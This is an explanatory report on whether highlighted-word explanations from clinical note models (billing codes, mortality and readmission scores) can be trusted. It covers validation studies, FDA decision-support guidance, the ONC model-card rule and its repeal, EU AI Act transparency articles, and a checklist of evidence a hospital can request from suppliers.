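*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of single predictions cannot make a model safe. Its main example is a heatmap on a chest X-ray of a patient with suspected pneumonia. The map shows which areas the model relied on, but not which features in those areas mattered. The model may have responded to cloudy lung tissue, the outline of the heart, or a texture that no radiologist would notice. People usually assume that it used the feature they would have looked for themselves.

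Highlighted words are more specific than highlighted patches of an image, but they still don't show how the model uses them. If "fall" is highlighted, a clinician can't tell whether the model treats it as an injury, a sign of old age or a word that often appears near "warfarin".

The explanation can also be wrong independently of the model. When a highlight looks odd, the user can't tell whether the model had a bad reason or the highlighting method misreported a good one. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, on data from the hospital that developed the model and from elsewhere, as a more direct route to safety. They caution against making explanations a condition for clinical use, but accept that explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model's overall behaviour.

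Experiments with clinicians mostly support relying on validation rather than highlights to justify a classification. In Jabbour and colleagues' X-ray study, heatmaps did not reliably keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. But validation measures errors only in the groups that someone decides to count.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 notes to which the warfarin model gave code 427.31.

| Patients | Notes | Wrong codes | Error rate |
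|---|---|---|---|
| Taking warfarin for another reason | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| All others | 940 | 20 | 2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

A hospital might accept an error rate of 6.5% without noticing that the code is wrong for most of the first group. Faithful highlights on "warfarin" would give someone a reason to suspect this and to count those patients separately to check. This is the best case for using explanations to find errors, and it is consistent with what Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

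Highlights can also help auditors, who want to know whether the record supports a bill rather than what the model did. An auditor can read the highlighted passage and decide for herself. Beckh and colleagues point out that a patient's codes determine how much the hospital receives, and that opaque models are an obstacle when outside authorities assess a system. They also compared the evidence that coders had marked with the official description of each code. For most codes the two had almost no words in common, though "snoring" and "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart) matched well. Searching for the official description would therefore often miss the evidence, so a highlight can save an auditor work even if it doesn't faithfully show why the model chose the code.

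People also want explanations so that they can contest a decision. Ploug and Holm (2020) argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* that patients need information about the data a system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how it shares the work with health professionals. A highlight provides very little of this, and an unfaithful one could lead a patient to contest the wrong thing. If the patient with the leg clot got the mistaken referral letter removed, the warfarin model could assign 427.31 again at the next admission.

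In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) recommends avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. For clinical notes, how much accuracy is lost by following this advice depends on the task. Naylor and colleagues' logistic regression predicted death nearly as well as BigBird, but in Mullenbach and colleagues' study, logistic regression was much less accurate at coding than the neural networks. A readable model can also learn a bad rule, as the asthma example shows, but the rule is easier to find.

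On balance, Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a highlight should not reassure anyone about an individual prediction. Their argument is weaker when people use highlights to find a passage or decide what to test further, because they then check the claim by other means.

### The FDA and the basis of a recommendation

American law treats some medical software as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Decision support software does not count as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, which can include discharge summaries. It must support a health professional's judgement rather than replace it. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

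The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways. Software that fails a criterion is not illegal, but it remains a device subject to the FDA's device rules.

For independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

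- the intended use, users and patients;
- the information the software needs and how good that information must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

Highlighted words would meet only part of the last item. The FDA adds that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient helps a professional. Highlights could contribute to that understanding if they are faithful, but would misinform the professional if they are not. They cannot supply the training data or the validation results. The FDA also says that the inputs behind a recommendation should not omit material information. This is a problem for any model that cuts off most of a long discharge summary, whatever it highlights in the rest.

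Some uses fail the review criterion regardless of the explanation. The FDA considers critical, time-sensitive decisions to leave too little time for a professional to review a recommendation independently. It also expects automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, to increase under pressure. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment would therefore probably still be classified as a device, even with perfect highlights.

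In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if it meets the other conditions and helps doctors and patients plan beforehand. In another, software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, remains a device.

It is less clear whether readmission scores support time-critical decisions, because a doctor planning a discharge may have an hour to read the note or only a few minutes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Software that only handles billing has a separate exemption in the same law, so a pure coding tool would not normally need to pass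 the review test.

### The American model card and its repeal

Electronic record systems come under different rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these "source attributes", which include who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists uses outside the tool's scope and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to reach a plain-language version of this information directly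 or through a link.

Highlighted words do not meet this requirement because the attributes describe the tool as a whole. A hospital could learn from the attributes that a model was trained only on intensive care notes from one city, but it could not learn this from a highlight on one patient's note.

The requirement still applies in early December 2026 but is due to end within weeks. In late October, ONC issued a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which it says reduces the burden on developers. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026.

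According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the repeal were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first reason is weak because the committee that decides whether to buy a tool needs a description of its training data, even if a doctor on a ward has little use for one. A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some made this point. The FDA is also an incomplete substitute, since many decision support tools fall outside its device rules.

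### The European AI Act

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to "high-risk" systems. AI software that counts as a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is normally the case for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A bedside mortality model would usually be high-risk for this reason. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. A tool that only suggests billing codes would probably fall into neither group.

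Three articles bear on explanations.

| Article | What it requires | Would highlights meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The hospital must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, features that help to explain the output. | In part. Highlights may be one such feature, but they do not replace the rest. |
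| 14, human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output and override it. | In part. Highlights may help with interpretation, but convincing unfaithful ones encourage automation bias. |
| 86, explanation of decisions | A person whom a decision significantly affects can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers most Annex III uses. | No. A list of words does not explain who decided, or how much the output counted. |

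Article 86 does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient could not use the article to demand an explanation of an ordinary mortality prediction, but she might be able to demand one if a triage system had helped staff decide how urgently to treat her.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the requirements were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Hospitals and suppliers should take the binding date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not from guides written for the original timetable.

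### What a hospital should ask to see

Four FDA researchers propose a reporting card in *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026). They designed it for medical images, but a hospital could adapt it. The card describes the explanation method, its intended use and the cases in which it fails, then reports four measurements. Plausibility corresponds to the claim about evidence, and fidelity to the claim about reliance. Consistency measures how little the explanation varies when the input changes slightly, and usefulness measures the explanation's effect on people's performance.

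The researchers tried two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and small rotations of the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. They did not measure usefulness in this demonstration, and none of the four measurements shows that a label is correct, so a hospital should ask for more than the card.

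| Ask for | A good answer includes |
|---|---|
| The origin of the highlight | The method, whether the model that chose the label also produced the highlight, and how much of the note it reads |
| Tests of reliance | Results of removing and keeping the highlighted words, for this version of the model on local notes, next to results for random words |
| Highlights for wrong labels | A sample of false alarms, with the share that reviewers found convincing |
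| Validation of the labels | Error rates on recent local records that experts coded independently, or calibration for predicted risks, with separate figures for any group in which a shortcut seems likely |
| Timing of the text | Proof that every passage existed at the moment when the model is supposed to make its prediction |
| Effect on decisions | A comparison of staff using the same model with and without highlights, with right and wrong labels counted separately |
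| Consistency | Highlights for reworded notes with the same meaning, along with the model's output for each version |

A hospital can do some of this itself. If its coders check a random sample of 200 suggested codes and find 30 wrong, the error rate is 15%, give or take about five percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a supplier's claim of 5%. The sample is too small to judge a code that appears in it only twice, so common and high-value codes need their own samples.

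Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 source attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. The reliance test results belong in the contract too, because retraining can change which words a model uses while its accuracy stays the same.

The hospital should also record each suggestion, its highlight and the reviewer's decision. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). A hospital that stores only the final codes cannot calculate the equivalent rate for its own model, and will not notice if its coders have stopped disagreeing with the model.
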